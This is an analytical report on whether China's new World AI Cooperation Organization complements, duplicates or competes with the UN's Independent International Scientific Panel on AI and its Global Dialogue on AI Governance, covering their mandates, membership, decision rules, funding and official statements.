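# Does China's World AI Cooperation Organization Complement or Duplicate the UN's AI Governance Bodies?

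## What has China set up, and what has the UN set up?

China initiated the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that will have its headquarters in Shanghai and is outside the United Nations system. WAICO is meant to help member states acquire and use AI, and to bring their policies and technical standards closer together. The UN has two new AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) consists of 40 experts who assess evidence about AI for governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting with no binding powers, open to all 193 UN member states and to companies, researchers and civil society groups.

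These bodies cover many of the same subjects and took shape at almost the same time. Whether WAICO will add to the UN's work or repeat it depends partly on what each body is allowed to do and which states take part.

### The order of events

China set out its general position in 2023 in a statement of principles called the Global AI Governance Initiative. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from SESEC, a European project that follows standardization in China, identifies two of those principles as leading towards WAICO. One is respect for national sovereignty in how states deploy AI. The other is developing AI as a global public good, under the UN framework, so that poorer countries can catch up.

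The UN's effort began the same year, when Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI in October 2023. In September 2024 that group recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, partly because it worried that many countries were being excluded. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) cites a UN count of 118 countries that had taken no part in any influential international process on governing AI. Later that September, UN member states decided to create the panel and the dialogue when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding framework for digital cooperation annexed to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. Diplomats in New York then spent several months negotiating the details, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

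China made its proposal shortly before those negotiations ended. Premier Li Qiang called for a world AI cooperation organization at the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held annually in Shanghai. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) dates the proposal to 26 July 2025. On 26 August, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which established the Panel and the Dialogue and set their terms.

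| Date | China and WAICO | United Nations |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Guterres appoints an advisory body on AI (October) |
| 22 September 2024 | | Member states adopt the Global Digital Compact |
| 26 July 2025 | Li Qiang proposes WAICO | |
| 26 August 2025 | | General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 |
| 25 September 2025 | | Formal launch of the Global Dialogue in New York |
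| 1 July 2026 | | Scientific Panel publishes its preliminary report |
| 6–7 July 2026 | | First Global Dialogue, in Geneva |
| 16 July 2026 | 29 states sign WAICO's founding agreement | |
| 30–31 July 2026 | Eight more states sign | |
| 6 November 2026 | China ratifies | |
| 18 November 2026 | Russia publishes its acceptance | |
| May 2027 | | Second Global Dialogue due, in New York |

Li Qiang spoke a month before the resolution, but ten months after UN members had decided in the Compact to create both bodies. China therefore wasn't acting because the UN had no plans, although it can look that way if WAICO is compared only with the resolution. The dates don't establish China's motive. A government might have read the Compact as a list of promises that needed an organization to carry them out, or as a reason to start an alternative before the UN bodies were well established.

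### What the UN bodies may do

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out the terms of both UN bodies. The four-page resolution, which the Assembly adopted without a vote, covers only civilian AI.

The Secretary-General publishes an open call for Panel members with selection criteria and draws up a list of 40 names, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. Member states may nominate people, and the Secretary-General must give those nominations "due consideration", but the experts serve in a personal capacity. The list must balance regions and genders. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff are ineligible, and candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The Panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed country and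 one from a developing country. China has the maximum of two members: Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, and Haitao Song, who heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute.

The Panel works from existing research. Its main product is one summary report a year, and it can also issue shorter briefs on particular themes. The resolution describes the report as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which limits what the Panel may recommend. For example, it could tell governments that developers' own safety tests miss certain kinds of failure, but not that they should license developers. In practice, findings can come close to recommendations. According to Fudan University's summary, the preliminary report points to a need for incident reporting and more independent testing of AI systems. A minister could reasonably take that as advice, though no government has to follow it.

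The Dialogue is a short event. It lasts up to two days a year, on the margins of another UN conference, and alternates between Geneva and New York. The programme consists of a plenary with a segment for senior government representatives, a presentation of the Panel's report, and discussions by theme. The resolution lists seven areas:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- gaps in countries' capacity
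- social, ethical, cultural and similar effects
- the compatibility of different governance approaches
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, again one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

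A co-chairs' summary is about the weakest document an international meeting can produce, since two people write it and it commits no state to anything. The second Dialogue should produce something somewhat stronger. Its co-chairs are to hold consultations among governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI internationally. If that succeeds, the UN will have a text that governments have negotiated, although it will be material for a later review of the Compact, not a treaty. The international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras, who has analysed WAICO's founding agreement article by article, says that the current UN initiatives cannot lead to binding law on AI and that nobody is discussing a treaty. Judging by the text of the resolution, he seems right.

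The resolution also comes with no budget. The Secretary-General has to support both bodies "within existing resources", and states, companies and foundations may add voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain donated to the Panel's first report, as did the Omidyar Network, a foundation.

The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the terms of the two UN bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. WAICO's founding agreement sets no comparable review date, judging by Magliveras's account of it. The UN bodies may therefore have to justify their continuation just as WAICO is getting started.

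### The first report and the first session

The Panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, only a few months after its first meeting. According to Fudan University, the Panel concluded that AI's capabilities are improving faster than people can measure or govern them, and that very few companies and countries can train the most advanced systems. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's top computing clusters. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, yet many countries lack the means to evaluate or audit the systems their citizens use. The Panel acknowledged that it could not establish several things, including AI's effect on labour markets, the risk of chemical and biological misuse, and how well existing governance tools work.

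The UN Panel's findings on inequality are the most relevant to a comparison with WAICO because they describe the problem that China gives as its reason for creating the organization. They also show the limit of the Panel's mandate, since the Panel can document a shortage of computing power but has none to distribute.

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with the Panel's report on the agenda. The resolution provided for discussion and a co-chairs' summary at that session but did not empower it to adopt rules. The harder work of finding agreed positions is left for New York in May 2027.

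### Does WAICO legally exist yet?

Nine days after the Geneva session ended, representatives of 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai, with Guterres among the guests. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" and calls the 29 signatories founding members. Eight more states signed in the last two days of July, bringing the total to 37. CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November there were 38 founding members, according to Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, whose remarks appear in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). He did not name the newest member.

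The "founding members" are so far members in name only. Signing a treaty of this kind normally expresses an intention to join, and a state takes on the treaty's obligations only when it ratifies or formally accepts the text. Magliveras explains that under Article 15 the agreement enters into force with three ratifications, which he considers the lowest sensible number. This low threshold should let WAICO begin work early, but it could also leave the organization with three members and many signatories that have not ratified.

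China was the first to ratify. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the agreement on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision, reprinted in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). On 18 November, Kazakov (2026) reported in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* that Russian Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement and had instructed the Foreign Ministry to notify the Chinese government. Acceptance ordinarily has the same legal effect as ratification, so Russia's should count as the second of the three.

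As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a third approval, so WAICO most likely does not yet exist as a legal entity. It has a treaty and a host city, but Guo said in November that preparations to establish it were still under way. A small state could have completed its ratification with hardly any press coverage, in which case the organization may already exist. The official count could also lag behind the news, because a decision in Beijing or Moscow is a domestic step and usually counts toward the treaty's total only after formal notification. Either way, entry into force is probably close, since one approval is missing and some three dozen other signatories could supply it.

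### Who has signed, and who has not

SESEC lists 37 signatories by name, mostly in Asia and Africa. The 16 in Asia, where SESEC counts Russia, include Indonesia, Pakistan, Vietnam, Iran, Malaysia and four Central Asian states. The 13 in Africa include South Africa, Ethiopia, Kenya, Algeria and Tanzania. The five in Latin America and the Caribbean are Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua and Venezuela, and the three in Europe are Belarus, Georgia and Serbia.

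SESEC cites an estimate by a centre linked to the Chinese government that the group accounts for nearly half of the world's territory and population. That looks high, because national population figures add up to about 40% of the world total. China alone makes up more than two-fifths of the group's population.

The United States is absent, and so are Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea, Australia and every member of the European Union. Many of these governments already have AI rules or forums of their own, and Magliveras doubts that WAICO's promoters were counting on them to join. The absences outside the West are better evidence of WAICO's reach. India, the world's most populous country and a member of BRICS with China, Russia and Brazil, has not signed. Nigeria, Egypt, Bangladesh, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Turkey are also missing from the list of 37, although one of them could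 conceivably be the unnamed 38th. Any state may still apply to join, but WAICO's decision-making body, the Council, must approve its membership.

All 37 states that have signed up to WAICO are UN members, so they can already take part in the Global Dialogue, but about four-fifths of the states with a place in the Dialogue have not signed up to WAICO.

### What would count as complementing, duplicating or competing

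People use these words loosely about international organizations, so they need fixed meanings before anyone can test a claim with them.

WAICO *complements* a UN body when it does a task that the body does not, or when it supplies resources or agreed positions that the body uses. For example, the Panel might report that researchers in Zambia cannot get enough computing power to test AI systems in local languages, and WAICO might then pay for the computing time with funds that the Panel does not have.

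WAICO *duplicates* a UN body when it does the same task for the same states without adding resources or coordinating the work. For example, a yearly WAICO survey of research on AI risks would duplicate the Panel's report if it covered the same studies and went to governments that already receive the report. Those governments would learn little from the second survey, which would still cost money to produce.

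One body *competes* with another if it produces rules or positions that conflict with the other's, or draws states' attention and money away from it. For example, WAICO would be competing with the UN if its members agreed in Shanghai that each government alone should decide how much human oversight an AI system needs, while the consultations in New York were settling on a common minimum.

WAICO might complement the UN on computing power while competing with it on standards, so the tests apply to each task separately.

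## Which tasks do they share, and which belong to only one?

The founding agreement gives WAICO a wider range of tasks than the UN gave either of its AI bodies. In Magliveras's account of the text, Article 2 sets four purposes: to make people-centred AI available to all, to expand international cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the AI gap between countries, and to deal with AI's risks together. Article 3 lists what WAICO should do about them:

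- run a platform that matches supply with demand among member states
- strengthen cooperation on capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, computing power, data and institutions that countries need
- align members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and build policy consensus
- cooperate on science and technology, and encourage open-source development
- promote global AI governance and "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework"
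- cooperate with other international organizations

The convergence clause requires WAICO only to promote convergence. Its wording suggests that WAICO should move towards the UN's position, which is a friendly signal, but Magliveras describes no obligation to give way in a disagreement or to report to the UN on its work. The clause also does not specify which UN process it means.

Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI. The UN General Assembly put the same limit on the Panel and the Dialogue, so all three bodies leave out military AI, which is a serious omission. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that bringing AI into the command of nuclear weapons would be "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which states would have to negotiate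 outside these three bodies.

Within the civilian field, the mandates compare as follows.

| Task | United Nations | WAICO | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | The Panel reports every year | Not among its listed functions | UN only |
| Policy discussion and consensus | The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year | The Council meets yearly; members are to build consensus | Shared |
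| Rules and technical standards | The Dialogue discusses compatibility; a UN agency, the ITU, develops standards | Members are to align their rules and standards | Shared, mainly with the ITU |
| Capacity-building | The Dialogue discusses it; a UN-supported network organizes help | First priority | Shared, with room for WAICO to add resources |
| Matching supply with demand | The same network lists what its members can offer | A platform for member states | Partly shared with the network |

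WAICO's mandate overlaps with UN work on four of the five tasks. Policy discussion is the only one where it overlaps mainly with the Panel or the Dialogue, the two new UN bodies. Comparing WAICO with only those two would therefore miss most of the possible duplication.

### Scientific assessment

WAICO's listed functions include nothing like the Panel's yearly review of research. WAICO is meant to promote scientific cooperation, which its members could do by paying for a shared laboratory, for example, without telling governments how reliable AI safety tests are.

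WAICO could move into assessment later. SESEC notes that its Council may set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, and a working group on AI risks would fit Article 2. Chinese institutions could supply the material. In July 2026, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University released an index of AI governance in 40 economies, described in *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026). The index has no stated connection to WAICO, but if the Council adopted something like it as an official yearly assessment, WAICO would begin to overlap with some of the Panel's work.

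For now, WAICO could more usefully choose its projects based on the Panel's findings instead of commissioning its own studies.

### Policy discussion and consensus

The same governments could easily discuss the same policy topics twice. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that the agenda of the first Global Dialogue included AI's opportunities and risks, the divide between countries, international cooperation and human oversight. All of these would fit within WAICO's purposes.

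Human rights is the main exception. It is one of the Dialogue's seven areas and was one of four priorities Guterres named in Geneva, but it doesn't appear in Magliveras's list of WAICO's purposes and functions. WAICO could still take it up, because China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the organization follows the purposes of the UN Charter, which include promoting respect for human rights.

A separate WAICO meeting wouldn't necessarily duplicate the UN's Dialogue. Groups of states, including the European Union, regularly agree on positions before UN negotiations, and WAICO's members could do the same before the second Dialogue. A text that some three dozen governments already supported might make it easier to reach common understandings there, but it could also make compromise harder if those governments were unwilling to change it. WAICO would come closest to duplicating the Dialogue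 if it held a general yearly debate unconnected to the UN's. A small government such as Lesotho's would probably have to send the same few officials to both.

### Rules and technical standards

Helping members align technical standards, which might specify how software should label an AI-generated video or how a laboratory should measure a medical system's error rate, is a central part of WAICO's mandate. The RCC, a regional communications body that includes Russia and several other former Soviet states, lists this task first among WAICO's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

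On standards, WAICO overlaps with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, rather than with the two new UN bodies, which cannot adopt standards. ITU develops standards alongside ISO and IEC, which are outside the UN. In a joint statement issued in Seoul, the three pledged to consider AI's social effects and human rights in their standards and to involve more kinds of participants, according to ITU. They also promised to cooperate more with companies on capacity-building, which is WAICO's first priority.

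Whether WAICO helps or hinders the ITU depends on which standards its members align with. Suppose the ITU publishes a method for labelling AI-generated video. If WAICO persuades all its members to use that method, it will help a UN standard spread. If they instead agree on an incompatible method, a company that sells the same product in Kenya and Germany may have to build two versions. Article 3, as Magliveras summarizes it, would allow either outcome.

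The Dialogue may also become more involved in this area. In his November speech, Guterres urged states to use the Dialogue and the Panel to build cooperation, including "common baselines for frontier AI systems" (the most advanced ones) and shared methods for evaluating risks. The Dialogue cannot impose baselines, but governments could include them in the common understandings they negotiate. WAICO's work on aligning rules would then overlap with the Dialogue's as well as the ITU's.

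### Capacity-building

Capacity-building is the hardest task to judge, because the UN already has several efforts under way, some of which China helped start. China also wants it to be WAICO's main work. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in July 2026 that WAICO would pursue it through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research. Nearly all of that could also take place through the UN.

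The UN effort began with General Assembly resolution 78/311, which China proposed and member states adopted by consensus in July 2024. The resolution encourages governments to help developing countries build AI capacity, but it provides no new staff or money. If WAICO trains officials or pays for computing time, it will be acting on that appeal rather than duplicating it.

Later in 2024, China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-building at the UN in New York. A group of friends is an informal set of UN delegations that promotes a subject. This Group's work is closer to what WAICO will do, since both involve governments exchanging views on the same problem, and China and Zambia have both signed WAICO's founding agreement. The Group could bring WAICO's experience into UN negotiations. But if WAICO's policy exchanges in Shanghai only repeat the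 Group's discussions, members will gain little from them.

WAICO's overlap with a UN-supported network of AI centres is more practical. Guterres said in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres to the network (United Nations, *Secretary-General*, 2026). The Fudan centre describes itself as a founding member and the network's Chinese representative, though it uses a slightly different English name for what is almost certainly the same network. It hosted a roundtable about the network that included researchers from Kenya, Cambodia and Senegal, all of which have signed up to WAICO.

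Some of the network's partners already do the kind of work WAICO plans. Khaled Ghedira of the African Scientific, Research and Innovation Council told the roundtable about an African academic network of around 40 institutions, which has trained teachers from 11 countries. Chuor Porchourng of the Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology described problems that training alone won't solve, including shortages of infrastructure, cultural bias in training data and a lack of good local content. WAICO could add much more by paying for computing equipment or local-language data that the network's centres can't afford than by offering the same teachers another introductory course.

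Guterres also said that he would soon recommend a Global Fund for AI to support developing countries. The fund was only a plan as of that speech, so any relationship with WAICO is hypothetical. WAICO might contribute to the fund, or the fund might pay for training that WAICO runs, since Article 9 of WAICO's founding agreement lets it accept money from international organizations. The more likely difficulty is that they would compete for money from the same donors.

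China has separately pledged 5,000 AI training places as a national commitment. It could fulfil this pledge without WAICO, so the full 5,000 shouldn't count as the organization's contribution. WAICO would add something if other members helped choose the courses, or if it brought in teachers and money that China wouldn't have provided alone.

Guterres said that a third of humanity is still offline and that developing countries receive very little private AI investment. With shortages this large, a second training programme with its own budget wouldn't be duplication in the sense used here, even if it taught the same subjects. The two organizations would waste effort if they surveyed the same ministries, or if both trained one group of officials while nobody trained another.

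### Matching supply with demand

WAICO's matching platform resembles the UN-supported network's "contribution list", which shows what each member can provide so that others can find it. Joseph Muliaro Wafula, who directs the Africa Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence, told the Shanghai roundtable that the network was prioritizing places such as Kenya as it put the list into practice.

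A Kenyan university might need computing time to train a Swahili speech-recognition system. If it found a Chinese centre's offer on the network's list, an identical offer on WAICO's platform would be of little use. WAICO would give the university a second option if it persuaded a cloud company to donate time that nobody had offered through the network.

WAICO's platform will probably be more commercial than the network's list. Xinhua's July report links matching to industrial cooperation and to "AI+", China's term for bringing AI into the rest of the economy. Article 9 also allows WAICO to earn "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras reads as permission to sell services. A ministry might therefore use WAICO to find a company to build a crop-forecasting system, while a university uses the UN-supported network to find a research partner.

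The platform's value also depends on how many suppliers it attracts. SESEC notes that most WAICO members have limited technological capabilities. Unless companies from outside China take part, much of the matching will connect Chinese suppliers with foreign customers. Members could still benefit from that, but they would have less choice than they might expect from a platform.

### Who decides, and who pays?

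WAICO will be better able to act than the Panel or the Dialogue. Under Articles 5 and 6, a Council of member states makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council could decide to buy computing power, for example, while the Dialogue's co-chairs can only summarize a discussion about it.

Under Article 7, at least two-thirds of all members must attend for the Council to decide anything. Members first try to reach consensus. If every effort to do so fails, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the members "present and voting" to pass.

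Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could pass a decision if all 29 original signatories joined, and that one vote could be enough if WAICO had only three members. Both figures are one too low if everyone present votes. Two-thirds of 29 is 19.3, so 20 members have to attend. Two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so 14 have to vote in favour. With three members, two have to attend and both have to agree, since two-thirds of two is 1.3.

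| Members | Attendance required | Votes to pass at minimum attendance | Votes to pass if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

The table assumes that nobody abstains. In UN practice, a member that abstains doesn't count as voting. If WAICO follows the same rule, Magliveras's totals become possible. If one of 20 members abstains, 13 of the remaining 19 are enough, and if one of two abstains, the other can decide alone.

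His wider concern about a very small membership is reasonable either way. Once the agreement takes effect, the Council must adopt financial regulations and, presumably, its own rules of procedure. If most signatories are slow to ratify, two of the first three members could outvote the third on rules that would apply to everyone who joined later. China would have good reason to wait, because rules made by so few states would weaken its claim that WAICO belongs to all its members.

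It's less clear how far a Council decision can bind a member that voted against it. Xinhua reported that membership wouldn't place unnecessary constraints on countries' AI development or affect their cooperation with others. That suggests China doesn't expect the Council to impose strict rules, although the wording doesn't rule out constraints deemed necessary.

Members will pay yearly contributions under Article 9. The Council will set them using the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. The Union has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider each member's level of development and ability to pay. The Panel and the Dialogue have no membership fees.

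WAICO may also accept money from governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift doesn't distort the organization's purposes. The UN must publish such gifts to its two bodies, but Magliveras mentions no similar duty for WAICO, so outsiders may find it harder to see whether an AI company is funding work that could benefit its own business.

Article 10 sets no criteria for membership, so the Council could refuse an applicant whose government disagreed with WAICO's members. Every UN member is entitled to take part in the Dialogue, so the Dialogue could not exclude one for that reason.

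### Does WAICO have a formal tie to the UN?

There is no public sign of an agreement between WAICO and the UN. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news service, describes WAICO as operating outside the UN system, and Xinhua reported in July only that its members would explore cooperation with the UN. Guterres's attendance at the signing created no legal connection, and WAICO's commitment to the purposes of the UN Charter doesn't give the UN any say in its decisions. If WAICO's founding agreement hasn't yet taken effect, WAICO can't sign an agreement of its own.

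Observer status in the General Assembly would give WAICO a modest link to the UN, since observers can attend public meetings and usually speak, but can't vote. A member state normally makes the request, the Assembly's legal committee considers it, and the Assembly decides. WAICO should qualify as an intergovernmental organization working on a subject that concerns the Assembly, but approval could take time. At the Assembly's 80th session, the committee recommended postponing a request from the Eurasian Economic Union until the following session, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*. Four of that bloc's five members have signed up to WAICO. The United Nations' *Observer status for the Islamic Organization for Food Security* records the same recommendation for that organization, which Kazakhstan had proposed.

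It would be simpler for WAICO to invite the UN or the ITU to its own meetings. SESEC reports that WAICO's Council may grant observer status to intergovernmental organizations. UN officials could then hear about a planned standard or training programme before members approved it. WAICO could probably also speak at the Global Dialogue without any special status, since companies and civil society groups already take part.

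A relationship agreement would go further. This is a treaty that sets out how an organization and the UN will work together, for example by exchanging documents, attending each other's meetings and consulting on their programmes. The International Atomic Energy Agency is legally independent of the UN, but it has had such an agreement since 1957 and reports to the General Assembly every year. A similar agreement could require WAICO to show the UN its training plans before finalizing them.

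## What do China, the UN and other governments say about the relationship?

WAICO has no known agreement with the UN, so officials' statements are the main evidence of how the two should work together. Chinese ministers have repeatedly promised that WAICO will support the UN, and Guterres has welcomed it. Their statements don't specify who will do which work.

### China's assurances

China promised to support the UN's two AI bodies before they existed. On 26 July 2025, the day Li Qiang proposed WAICO, the Shanghai conference released a plan for governing AI, translated in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Point 11 endorses the planned Panel and Dialogue and treats the UN as the "main channel" for helping developing countries close the digital divide. China now wants WAICO to do very similar work, but the plan doesn't mention WAICO. On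 technical standards, it encourages countries to rely on the ITU, ISO and IEC. The plan is an appeal to all parties and doesn't bind China or anyone else.

That afternoon, China's deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said that China would back the UN's role as the main channel for governing AI, and that WAICO would "complement the efforts of the U.N. and its relevant specialized agencies" (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). The Chinese wording in China Daily's *世界人工智能合作组织 global AI cooperation organization* (2025) is 有益补充, a "useful supplement", which suggests a slightly more junior role than the English does. The ITU is one of the UN's specialized agencies, so China's promise covers standards as well as the Panel and the Dialogue.

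But Ma also wanted WAICO to align countries' rules and technical standards and "gradually form a broadly agreed global AI governance framework". That would be a large role for an organization meant to supplement the UN. He didn't explain how states outside WAICO would come to accept the framework, or whether WAICO's members would take it to the UN.

Two months later, at the launch of the Global Dialogue in New York, Ma (2025) used nearly the same words about a global framework, but this time he tied them to the UN's role as the main channel. He mentioned WAICO separately, hoping for "mutual reinforcement" between it and the Dialogue in spreading AI's benefits. He may have adjusted the speech for a UN audience, but the two versions suggest different arrangements. In the Shanghai version, China would use WAICO to build the framework, whereas in New York Ma presented it as a task for all sides,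 with the UN at the centre.

Xi Jinping presented WAICO to Asia-Pacific leaders on 1 November 2025. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), he hoped it would provide public goods through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

The next major text is the chair's statement from the 2026 conference, where states signed WAICO's founding agreement. A chair's statement normally commits none of the participants. Point 11, reproduced in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), supports a central role for the UN and backs the Dialogue and the Panel "in playing their due roles", but doesn't define those roles. It also expresses concern about the fragmentation of AI governance, which is a little awkward because the conference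 had just added another organization. China could reply that WAICO brings in countries that earlier forums left out.

The statement's closing paragraph is vaguer about cooperation than Ma was in 2025. It provides for WAICO to communicate with other international organizations and explore "appropriate forms of cooperation", but doesn't name the UN. The passage on standards recommends that countries recognize one another's standards, but omits the 2025 plan's reference to the ITU, ISO and IEC. The statement may leave these organizations out only because it is shorter.

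*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026) records a reporter from The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, asking directly about the organization's relationship with the UN. Lin replied that China was committed to governing AI "under the UN framework" and supported the Global Digital Compact. He did not say how the organization and the UN would divide tasks, although the question gave him the opportunity.

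Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further when he met Guterres the same day. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026) lists supporting the UN "in playing its primary role in the field of AI" as one of three reasons for establishing WAICO. This is the clearest Chinese statement that WAICO should be secondary to the UN. However, supporting the UN isn't among the four purposes Magliveras finds in Article 2 of the founding agreement. The nearest provision is Article 3's promise to promote convergence with the UN process.

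### Has China moved from rules to practical help?

Commenting on ratification for the Foreign Ministry on 9 November 2026, Guo Jiakun said that China would bring WAICO into operation and focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for countries of the Global South. In the remarks Xinhua reported, he also spoke of building a just global system for governing AI, but he did not mention technical standards or the UN.

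There is little evidence that China has changed its policy, although this looks like a shift from Ma's hopes for a global framework towards practical help, where WAICO could most easily add to the UN's work. Practical cooperation was already the first of Ma's goals in 2025, and Lin was still talking about aligning rules and standards in July 2026. The founding agreement, which China has now ratified, also includes that task. Guo didn't mention the UN, but he was giving a short answer about ratification, so the omission doesn't show that China has dropped its earlier assurances.

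China is also asking the UN to do more about capacity-building, so it evidently wants both the UN and the World AI Cooperation Organization to work on it. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel in February 2026, China's representative urged it to treat the subject as a "core issue", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

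These speeches and press answers do not legally bind China, but other governments can cite them to press China to do what it promised. If WAICO adopted a standard that conflicted with an ITU standard, for example, Brazil could remind China that it promised to complement the UN's agencies.

### What did Guterres endorse?

Guterres (2026) named WAICO only once in his 17 July speech to the Shanghai conference, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*. He praised China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and called WAICO "its natural development". He then turned to the Global Digital Compact, which he said China had fully supported. He argued that a handful of countries or companies couldn't be allowed to govern AI and that every nation needed a seat at the table, adding that "the table has now been built through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance".

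Supporters of WAICO can quote Guterres's first remark, and people who want the UN to lead can quote his second. The two are compatible, because he could welcome a Chinese-initiated organization that trains officials and still want worldwide discussions to take place in the Dialogue. That seems the most natural reading of the speech, since he described WAICO as the outcome of a Chinese initiative and the Dialogue as the place where every country has a seat.

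He asked for "full support" for the UN-backed capacity-building network and his proposed fund, but requested nothing for WAICO. His call for governance that is "inclusive, networked, and anchored in international law" leaves room for WAICO, since a network implies several organizations, but gives it no specific role.

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the "natural development" remark and the line about every nation needing a seat at the table, but omits the next sentence, where Guterres identifies the table as the Global Dialogue. A reader could easily think he meant WAICO.

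China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported a stronger endorsement from Guterres at his meeting with Wang Yi. According to the ministry, he said that the UN would support WAICO "in playing an important role" and that he fully endorsed the main proposals in Xi's conference speech. This is one side's summary of a diplomatic meeting, so Guterres's own published speech is better evidence of his position. Neither is a decision by the UN's member states. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor will have to decide how closely UN staff work with WAICO.

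Other UN officials were supportive but spoke in general terms. Golestan Radwan, chief digital officer of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), told CGTN that more cooperation on AI was needed, "but I think UN also has a lot to contribute" (Wu, 2026, *World AI Conference*). She offered UNEP's help on AI's environmental effects, where WAICO could draw on UN expertise. Danil Kerimi, vice-chair of an oversight committee at the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, welcomed China's pledge of training places because others could check whether China met it. His comment did not address WAICO's relationship with the UN.

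Caixin's *U.N. Officials Urge Multilateral AI Rules to Avert Economic Divide* (2026) reports that UN officials and other speakers at a forum during the conference called for multilateral mechanisms to govern AI. "Multilateral" could describe either the UN or WAICO. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, was similarly cautious a year earlier. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with U.N. Under-Secretary-General* (2025), he praised China's role in AI governance and offered practical cooperation, but the summary of his remarks does not mention WAICO.

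### What do the members want?

Kazakhstan wants WAICO to do more than supplement the UN. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said in Shanghai that it could become a leading international institution shaping the future of AI, according to Xinhua. Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, is also interested in rules, which WAICO could leave to the UN even if it led on training. Kemelova (2026), in *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions*, quotes him as saying that countries now compete for "the opportunity to help shape international AI rules".

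As one of 193 states in the Global Dialogue, Kazakhstan has less influence there than it would have in a Council of about 40. It also has practical reasons for joining. Kemelova reports that the government has offered to host WAICO's first meeting and a regional office for Central Asia, and expects membership to help attract investment. (She also lists Egypt among the original signatories, which conflicts with SESEC's list.)

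Brazil has put more emphasis on the UN. On 19 June 2026, less than a month before WAICO's signing ceremony, its representative called the UN "the most legitimate, inclusive, and appropriate forum" for global discussions on AI, according to an automatic transcript (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The representative also warned against fragmentation and called compatible technical standards an economic necessity for developing countries. Brazil then signed WAICO's agreement, so it presumably thinks WAICO can exist without replacing the UN. If it holds to its June position, it should oppose any attempt within WAICO to create incompatible standards.

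Georgia also supports both. It joined an EU statement welcoming the Panel in February 2026 and signed up to WAICO at the end of July.

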